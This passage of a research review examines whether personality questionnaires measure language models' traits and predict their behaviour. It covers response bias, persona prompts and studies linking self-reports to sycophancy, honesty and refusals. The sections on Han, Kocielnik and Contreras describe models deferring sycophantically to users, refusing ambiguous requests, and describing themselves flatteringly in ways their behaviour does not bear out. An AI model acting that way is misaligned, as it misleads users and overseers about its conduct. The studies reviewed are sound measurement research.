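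A classifier trained on four rounds of answers identified the models in the fifth round 81 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by guessing. When trained on one language and tested on the other, it was right up to 78 per cent of the time. The pattern of unanswered items alone identified the models in 67 to 78 per cent of cases. DeepSeek-V3.2 left 38 per cent of the items unanswered after up to five attempts, while Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite left 2 per cent.

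These results show that models respond in distinctive ways, but Shao and colleagues did not separate personality traits from response bias. A model that always leans towards agreeing with questionnaire items is as easy to recognise as one that is always agreeable. The program also used answers to individual items, so it could have relied on oddities unrelated to any broad trait.

The nine models' shared profile is harder to explain by yea-saying. Most of them scored high on both openness and emotional stability. On the 50-item IPIP, yea-saying raises openness but lowers emotional stability, because most stability items describe being upset or worried. Nay-saying has the opposite effect. Neither could produce high scores on both, so another influence, such as alignment training, must be involved.

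Better evidence for real differences between models comes from a study with no personality items. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 kinds of scale, such as how pleasant, concrete or moral a word is. They divided the variation in ratings into four parts: how the models as a group rated a word, how high each model's ratings were overall, how each model departed from the others on specific words, and noise. The third part, which cannot come from a general preference for high or low numbers, averaged 16.9 per cent of the variation, ranging from 4.8 per cent for pleasantness to 34.0 per cent for whether a word seemed masculine or feminine.

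A model's departures on one kind of rating were easier to predict from its own departures on the other 13 kinds than from other models' departures. Models can therefore differ in how they respond to particular content even when a Big Five questionnaire barely distinguishes them. It is still unclear whether these differences affect what models do elsewhere, and they need not correspond to anything in human personality.

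### Good results with assigned characters

*MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) is another apparent exception. It used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a test of personality and mental disorder with 567 true-or-false statements. Each model answered as 100 characters with ordinary hobbies and jobs. The researchers then added sentences that made a characteristic such as depression or anger weaker or stronger.

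Most alphas were around .8, similar to published values for people. In the large instruction-tuned models tested for validity, a strong description moved the score in the expected direction 98 to 100 per cent of the time. Vasiliuk and colleagues conclude that the MMPI is a valid test of personality traits in language models. But as in earlier experiments with assigned characters, the scores show only that the models could follow a description consistently.

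The MMPI also has built-in checks for careless or one-sided answering, which most Big Five inventories lack. The researchers excluded Falcon-7B Instruct after one check showed that it answered "true" 96 per cent of the time. Another check flagged models that answered inconsistently, and those that scored worst on it also had untrustworthy alphas. These checks can detect the most biased models, but a model with a smaller bias can still pass.

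### Which respondents to compare

Meyer and colleagues treated each model as one respondent in its default state because they consider this most relevant to actual use. Someone who thinks a personality belongs to the character a model plays could object that researchers should instead compare many different characters as respondents.

The same equation can give opposite results for the two populations. In the next table, three models have the same default extraversion but different biases, and then one of them plays three characters.

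| Respondent | Trait | Bias | Forward mean | Reverse mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, default | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Model B, default | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Model C, default | 3 | +0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Model C as a recluse | 2 | +0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Model C as an ordinary neighbour | 3 | +0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Model C as a party host | 4 | +0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

The forward and reverse means have a correlation of +1 across the three default models, which differ only in bias, and −1 across model C's three characters, which differ only in the trait. A questionnaire can therefore distinguish assigned characters well, as Serapio-García and colleagues found, and still measure mostly bias when researchers compare the models themselves.

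Using characters does not settle the question of the five factors. Sühr and colleagues also used characters and did not find the five factors. Their descriptions included diets and hobbies, which have little to do with most of the five traits, so the models may have had too little information to produce the structure. A researcher could obtain five factors by writing characters whose traits vary independently, or a single factor by writing only characters with either all desirable or all undesirable traits, but either result would largely reflect the choice of characters.

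Serapio-García and colleagues had a similar concern about their own data. They judged conventional factor analysis unsuitable because their simulated respondents reused the same biographies with different instructions and so lacked the random variation found among people. They also explored the factor structure of 13 models' answers, but they set the number of factors at five beforehand, so the analysis could not show whether five was the right number.

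Default models are not a random sample either. Models from the same family share training data and methods, so two versions of Llama are less independent than two unrelated people. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) notes that even defining the population of language models is difficult, and that the same question may have a different meaning for different models. A factor analysis of 244 models describes those models, and another selection could give a different structure.

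### What balanced keying can repair

The BFI-2 suits models better than the original BFI or the 50-item IPIP because its equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items cancel a constant bias. Researchers who use an unbalanced inventory can still average the forward- and reverse-keyed items separately and calculate the trait score from the two means, as long as each trait has enough items of both kinds.

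Studies should report response bias as well as trait scores. A model that answers 5 to all 60 items of the BFI-2 scores 3 on every trait, which looks like a moderate personality. Only the response bias of +2 shows that the content of the items made no difference to its answers.

Balancing the items corrects the scale scores for acquiescence, but not the individual answers. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* found that a factor analysis of people's answers still needed a separate acquiescence factor. In *Two Forms of Social Inequality in Students' Socio-Emotional Skills*, a model with the five traits and an acquiescence factor fitted students' answers to a short inventory well. Sühr and colleagues tried a similar correction on the BFI-2, but the calculation did not converge for any of their language models. The missing five-factor structure in language models'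 answers is therefore not simply due to researchers forgetting to correct for acquiescence.

A simpler method, described in *Measuring single constructs by single items*, is to take a respondent's average answer to all the items as an index of acquiescence and subtract it from each answer. This works only if the items balance one another. If most items describe desirable qualities, a respondent who has those qualities will also have a high average, and the subtraction will remove part of the trait. More elaborate statistics do not necessarily help. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* systematically tested one widely used type of correction and found that it did not help separate respondents' true scores from the effects of item wording.

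Meyer and colleagues suggest an easier way to balance an existing inventory than writing new items. Researchers could reverse the answer scale for half of the items, so that 5 means "strongly agree" for some and "strongly disagree" for others. A preference for high numbers would then cancel out. Nobody has tested this yet, and it would not remove a preference for the word "agree". Reversing the scale for all the items does not solve the problem, because the bias still affects every item in the same direction.

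No form of balancing removes social desirability. Suppose training has led a model to describe itself favourably, and it answers 5 to "Is helpful and unselfish with others" and 1 to "Starts quarrels with others". The equation gives it an agreeableness of 5 and a bias of 0, the same result as for a person who really is kind. The flattering answer to each item is also the agreeable one, so the answers can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

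## Whether questionnaire scores predict behaviour

A questionnaire alone cannot distinguish a model that behaves kindly from one that only describes itself as kind. Researchers have therefore compared models' questionnaire scores with their choices in psychological tasks, the replies they are likely to give to real questions, and ratings from people who talk to them.

### Self-reports and choices in four tasks

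In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) first examined how training changes a model's self-report. They gave the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation (self-control and the pursuit of goals) to six base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. Their Big Five scores also predicted their self-regulation scores more strongly, mostly in the same directions as in people. Han and colleagues see this as a more coherent profile. However, alignment training encourages flattering self-descriptions, which could have much the same effect.

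They then gave four tasks to 12 instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Task | What the model does | What the researchers score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards bring rewards and bad ones penalties | Number of cards |
| Sycophancy | Answers a moral dilemma, then answers again after reading a user's opposing opinion | Whether it changes its answer |
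| Honesty | Answers factual questions and rates its confidence, then rates it again on review | Whether confidence matches accuracy and stays the same |
| Implicit bias | Pairs terms for two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad" | Strength of the stereotyped pairings |

Research on people suggested a direction for most links between a trait and behaviour on a task, such as more agreeable people conforming more. In the language models, about 24 per cent of the links were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those went in the same direction as in people, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Only Qwen3 235B matched the human directions clearly more often than chance, at 82 per cent.

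Only about 5 per cent of links should be significant by chance. The scores may therefore carry some information about behaviour, though in a different pattern from that seen in humans, or the analysis may have treated repeated outputs from one model as more independent than they are.

The test also compared each model mainly with itself, measuring whether its self-ratings and choices changed together across three ordinary system prompts and three temperatures, with three runs of each combination. A model that was always agreeable and always deferential would show no correlation, because neither score would vary. The result is good evidence that small fluctuations in a model's self-ratings do not predict its choices, but weaker evidence about whether a model with a high agreeableness score defers more than one with a low score.

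### Persona prompts change tone more than choices

Persona prompts change self-reports much more than behaviour. Han and colleagues tried three ways of prompting models to be agreeable. All three strongly raised self-reported agreeableness, but sycophancy increased slightly or not at all. Prompts for self-regulation raised self-reported self-regulation but did not significantly change risk-taking.

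In other experiments, persona prompts did change how models wrote social-media posts or how users perceived them. Those experiments measured tone, while Han and colleagues measured decisions. The findings seem compatible, because a model can sound warm and still give the same answer to a moral dilemma.

*Can LLM "Self-report"?* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared how persona prompts affected chatbots' self-reports and users' impressions of them. The researchers made 500 chatbots from GPT-4o, each prompted to be extremely high or low on one trait. Each of 500 people then talked to one chatbot in one of five settings, such as a job interview or travel planning, and rated it on a 15-item version of the BFI-2. The chatbots also answered three inventories about themselves.

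The next table shows results averaged over the five settings. The second and third columns show how much higher the chatbots prompted to be high on a trait scored than those prompted to be low, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Trait | Difference in self-report | Difference in users' ratings | Correlation between self-report and users' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.6 | 0.5 | .23 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.7 | 0.6 | .25 |
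| Extraversion | 3.6 | 0.7 | .20 |
| Agreeableness | 3.4 | 2.4 | .58 |
| Neuroticism | 3.8 | 1.0 | .33 |

The largest possible difference is 4, so the self-reports followed the prompts almost perfectly. This is unsurprising, because the researchers told each chatbot to answer based on its personality description. Agreeableness was the only trait users clearly noticed. Chatbots prompted to be careless rated themselves 1.1 for conscientiousness on average, while users gave them 3.5, above the midpoint. A designer who checked only the self-report would wrongly expect users to find the assistant very careless.

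In Zou and colleagues' study, the five correlations between chatbots' self-reports and users' ratings average .32. Zou and colleagues call this agreement poor, but it is only slightly below the .36 average between people's self-reports and others' ratings in a meta-analysis they cite. The comparison is rough because extreme prompts make agreement easier to find, while relying on a single rater after one short conversation makes it harder. In the Hazumi corpus, where strangers watched a person in one conversation, the average correlation was .21.

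Agreement also varied with the setting. For conscientiousness, the correlation was .47 when the chatbot helped with problems in public service and −.03 when it gave emotional support. With about 100 chatbots per setting, chance could explain some of that difference, but probably not all of it. A chatbot has few opportunities to seem organised or careless in a conversation about someone's distress.

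Users' ratings of a chatbot's traits predicted how much they liked the experience far better than the chatbot's self-reports did. In travel planning, the quality of the experience correlated .76 with perceived conscientiousness and .04 with self-reported conscientiousness. However, the same person rated both the chatbot's traits and the experience, so a halo effect could explain much of the difference. A fairer comparison would use one user's trait ratings to predict another user's satisfaction with the same chatbot.

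### The replies a model is likely to write

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared the questionnaire profiles of eight open models with the replies the models were likely to give to everyday queries. They used the Value Portrait dataset, which has 104 real queries with five possible replies each. In one query, the writer wonders whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend. Earlier, 681 people had rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking and had filled in the BFI-10. A reply counts as expressing a trait if its similarity ratings correlated at least .30 with people's scores on that trait.

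The researchers used the probabilities that each model assigned to the tokens to calculate how likely it was to write each reply. A model's score for agreeableness, for example, is the log-probability of the agreeable replies, averaged first within each query and then across queries. They ranked the five traits by these scores and again by questionnaire scores.

Averaged over the eight models, the trait rankings from the BFI and the BFI-10 correlated .77. The ranking from likely replies correlated only .26 with the BFI and .11 with the BFI-10. A single model's correlation is very imprecise because it is based on only five traits, and individual correlations with the BFI ranged from −.50 to .90. The difference between .77 and the two lower averages was still statistically significant.

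Longer replies tend to get lower total log-probabilities, so a trait could rank low just because the replies that express it are long. If a model's average log-probability is −1.5 per token, for example, a reply of 40 tokens scores −60 and one of 60 tokens scores −90. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with averages per token, and the gap remained. But the replies for different traits often answer different queries, and replies to some queries may be easier to predict. Comparing an agreeable reply with the other four replies to the same query would be a cleaner test.

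The two methods also differed in how consistent a model's scores were across items for the same trait. On the BFI, the trait an item belongs to accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in a model's item scores. In the likely replies, it accounted for no more than expected by chance, so a model that favoured one agreeable reply was not especially likely to favour another.

Song and colleagues suspect that models answer questionnaires consistently because the wording reveals the trait. When asked whether an item measured a given trait, the models had an average F1 score of .83 on BFI items but only .09 on the replies. The researchers then rewrote the BFI to hide the traits, changing "is talkative", for example, to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The share of variation that the traits explained fell from 49 to 24 per cent. Some of this drop may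 instead have occurred because the new item describes a more extreme habit than being talkative.

### Asking about the behaviour itself

A questionnaire might predict behaviour better if its questions were about that behaviour. In June 2026, Kocielnik and colleagues tested this on 11 models, using the same four tasks as Han and colleagues. They compared the Big Five with the Theory of Planned Behavior, a psychological theory in which a person's intention to do something predicts whether they do it. The intention depends on their attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel, and how much control they think they have.

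Questions based on this theory name the action and the situation. The researchers asked whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in this game, rather than whether it was cautious in general. Each task had two opposed versions of the questionnaire. For sycophancy, one was about relying on independent judgement and the other about deferring when uncertain. Three temperatures, three random seeds, three system prompts and the two versions gave 54 runs per model and task.

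When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions correlated with behaviour at .40 on average for risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. This is close to the .47 correlation between intentions and behaviour in research on people. Including implicit bias lowered the average to .25. For each of the first three tasks, the most strongly correlated Big Five trait reached only .06 or .07. Across the models, the researchers tested 88 links between a trait and a task and found three significant, fewer than the roughly four expected by chance.

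The comparison favours the specific questions because their two versions recommend opposite behaviour, which can make both the answers and the choices vary. The Big Five items have no opposed versions, so a model's trait scores vary mainly because of temperature, seed and system prompt. The broad questionnaire might also have predicted behaviour better if half the models had been asked to consider being bold and half to consider being careful.

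### Why separate conversations removed some links

A company tests a model before release in different conversations from the ones its customers will have, so Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. The table shows the most predictive specific scale for each task, and the last column shows how closely the behaviour matched between the two arrangements.

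| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour across the two arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

The link between questionnaire scores and sycophancy disappeared in new conversations because the questionnaire had been influencing the behaviour. Within the same conversation, the questions are still in the model's input when a user disagrees with it. Questions about independent judgement act like a mild instruction to stand firm, while questions about deferring push the model towards agreeing. The models' self-reports about sycophancy stayed fairly similar (r = .59), so the change was in their behaviour.

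Most of the link for honesty remained, which suggests that a model's attitude to stating its confidence and its use of confidence ratings partly come from the same training. Kocielnik and colleagues consider this provisional. One version of the honesty questionnaire concerns accurate confidence and the other steady confidence, so the researchers could not contrast them as they did for the other tasks. The link for risk-taking was weak in both arrangements, and the drop was not significant.

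The negative link for implicit bias hardly changed. Kocielnik and colleagues interpret it as a sign that models with stronger intentions to be fair produce more stereotyped pairings, as sometimes happens when people try to suppress a bias. The scoring could explain the link more simply. To combine the two versions of each questionnaire, the researchers adjusted the sign of the behavioural score according to the behaviour each version described. Suppose a model always has a bias score of 0.6, and rates its intention to be unbiased 5 and its intention to answer quickly and intuitively 2. Its adjusted bias scores are −0.6 with the first version and +0.6 with the second, so the higher intention goes with the lower score and the correlation is −1, even though the model's behaviour never changed. A constant bias would also explain why the adjusted scores matched almost perfectly across conversations.

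Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall link between questionnaire scores and behaviour in separate conversations. Qwen3 235B, which had done best in Han and colleagues' study, fell from .72 to −.14.

Giving the models a lasting character did not restore the links between self-reports and behaviour. When Kocielnik and colleagues had them play 30 different characters, self-reports became more stable across conversations in three quarters of the model-task combinations. But the correlation rose only to .09 for sycophancy and fell to .38 for honesty, and no model gained a new reliable link.

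Most of these results concern changes within one model. Kocielnik and colleagues add that differences in self-report between models do correlate with differences in behaviour, so questionnaires may still help someone choose a model. Testing that properly requires many models and a broad sample of each one's behaviour.

### A questionnaire about models' own habits

Contreras carried out such a test in June 2026, in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. The 300 questions covered habits such as agreeing with users too readily and refusing harmless requests. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every question 30 times. If human trait words were the reason self-reports failed to predict behaviour, these questions should have predicted it better.

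To sample behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 everyday user prompts, each giving models a chance to show one of the five factors found in their answers. Each model replied to every prompt five times, for 2,500 replies in total. Three LLM judges rated the replies on all five factors, but no judge rated models from its own developer. A group of 151 people also rated 300 of the replies, giving a typical model 37 ratings. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

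| Factor | How high scorers describe themselves | Self-report and people | Self-report and LLM judges | People and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapting to the user, structured, engaged | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | Keeping to the request, withholding judgement | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | Cautious, refusing ambiguous requests | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | Original, confident, opinionated | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
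| Verbosity | Adding disclaimers, preambles and offers | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | | .09 | .13 | .51 |

Human and LLM judges' ratings of the models' behaviour agreed moderately well with each other, but neither set closely matched the models' self-reports. Noise in the human ratings cannot explain most of the gap, because their reliability, which ranged from .31 to .62 across the factors, would still allow correlations of roughly .55 to .78 with a perfect self-report.

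Guardedness provides the clearest evidence, because people's ratings of it were the most reliable and agreed best with the judges' ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as almost two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

Verbosity is a partial exception. Its human ratings have a reliability of only .31, which limits the correlation to √.31 = .56, and the observed correlation of .40 is 71 per cent of that limit. But self-reported verbosity barely correlated with the number of words in a model's replies (r = .12), and correlated more strongly with how often the model offered to do something further (r = .35). Models' questionnaire answers may therefore reflect how often they add unrequested extras more than how much they write.

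Self-reports of responsiveness agreed significantly better with the LLM judges than with people, although this was a single test with p = .04. A developer who checked this scale only against LLM judges would have thought it worked well.

### Consistent answers and weak predictions

Contreras's five scales have alphas between .93 and .97, but a high alpha requires only that the questions share some common influence. The alpha of .936 for the 16 guardedness questions implies that pairs of them correlate about .48 on average, but something other than caution could cause this.

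Training may shape how a model describes itself separately from how it acts, as Contreras also suggests. Suppose one developer trains on many examples in which the assistant calls itself careful, and another trains on many in which it calls itself open and helpful. The first model will agree with most of the guardedness questions and the second will reject them, which produces a high alpha. But whether either model refuses an ambiguous request depends on other examples, which show how to handle such requests. If the two kinds of examples are unrelated across developers, the scale will be internally consistent but won't predict refusals.

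The method also raised the alphas in ways unrelated to behaviour. Contreras averaged 30 answers to each question, which removes most of the random variation, and then kept only the 100 of 240 statements that best fitted the five factors.

The correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 25 models. With that many models, a correlation must be about .40 to be statistically significant, and Contreras estimates that a study would need about 50 models for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of that size. The 95 per cent confidence interval for verbosity runs from −.18 to .70, so the apparent exception could be due to chance. For boldness, the interval runs from −.33 to .47, so a moderate link is still possible. The average over the five factors is more precise, with an interval from −.07 to .18.

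Several of the 25 models also share a developer, and the verbosity scale, the only one that seemed to predict behaviour, depends most on a single developer. When OpenAI's four models were left out, the similarity between the new verbosity factor and the original was .61. Researchers usually require .95 to treat two factors as the same.

### Whether weak prediction in people excuses the result

Supporters of the Big Five have a good answer to its results on the four tasks: broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. Kocielnik and colleagues' confidence interval for the correlation between neuroticism and risk-taking runs from −.10 to .15. This excludes a correlation of .20 but not one of .10, which would be unremarkable in people. Neither their study nor Han and colleagues' shows that the Big Five predicts such choices worse in models than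 in people.

This defence is weaker for persona prompts. Suppose a prompt raises agreeableness by three standard deviations. If the trait affected conformity about as strongly as a correlation of .20 suggests, conformity should rise by 3 × .20 = 0.6 standard deviations. Han and colleagues' estimates for sycophancy range from about zero to roughly a third of a standard deviation. The calculation is only a guide, because a correlation between people does not show what would happen if someone's personality changed.

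Questions narrower than the Big Five have also failed to predict models' behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues asked models directly about deferring to others, but the answers did not predict whether the models deferred in separate conversations. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match the models' behaviour in related practical tasks, and some correlated negatively with it.

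Contreras's study also avoids the problem of single acts, because the LLM judges rated about 100 replies from each model. The appropriate human comparison is therefore the agreement between self-reports and other people's ratings, which was .36 in the meta-analysis that Zou and colleagues cite. The models' average agreement was much lower, at .09 with human raters and .13 with the LLM judges.

Song and colleagues also checked whether people's questionnaire scores relate to the replies in their dataset. They used data from four fifths of the participants to work out which replies expressed each trait, then tested the result on the rest. People in the remaining fifth identified more with replies that matched their own questionnaire scores. But the participants only rated replies that others had written. Asking them to write their own would have been closer to the test that the models took.

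The fairest test of the Big Five would compare many models' trait scores with ratings of the same traits over many replies, but none of these studies includes one. Contreras's published data would make it fairly easy. All 25 models also answered the BFI, but people rated their replies only on the five new factors. Researchers could ask new raters to score the same replies for the Big Five and check whether models with high BFI agreeableness scores also write replies that raters find agreeable.
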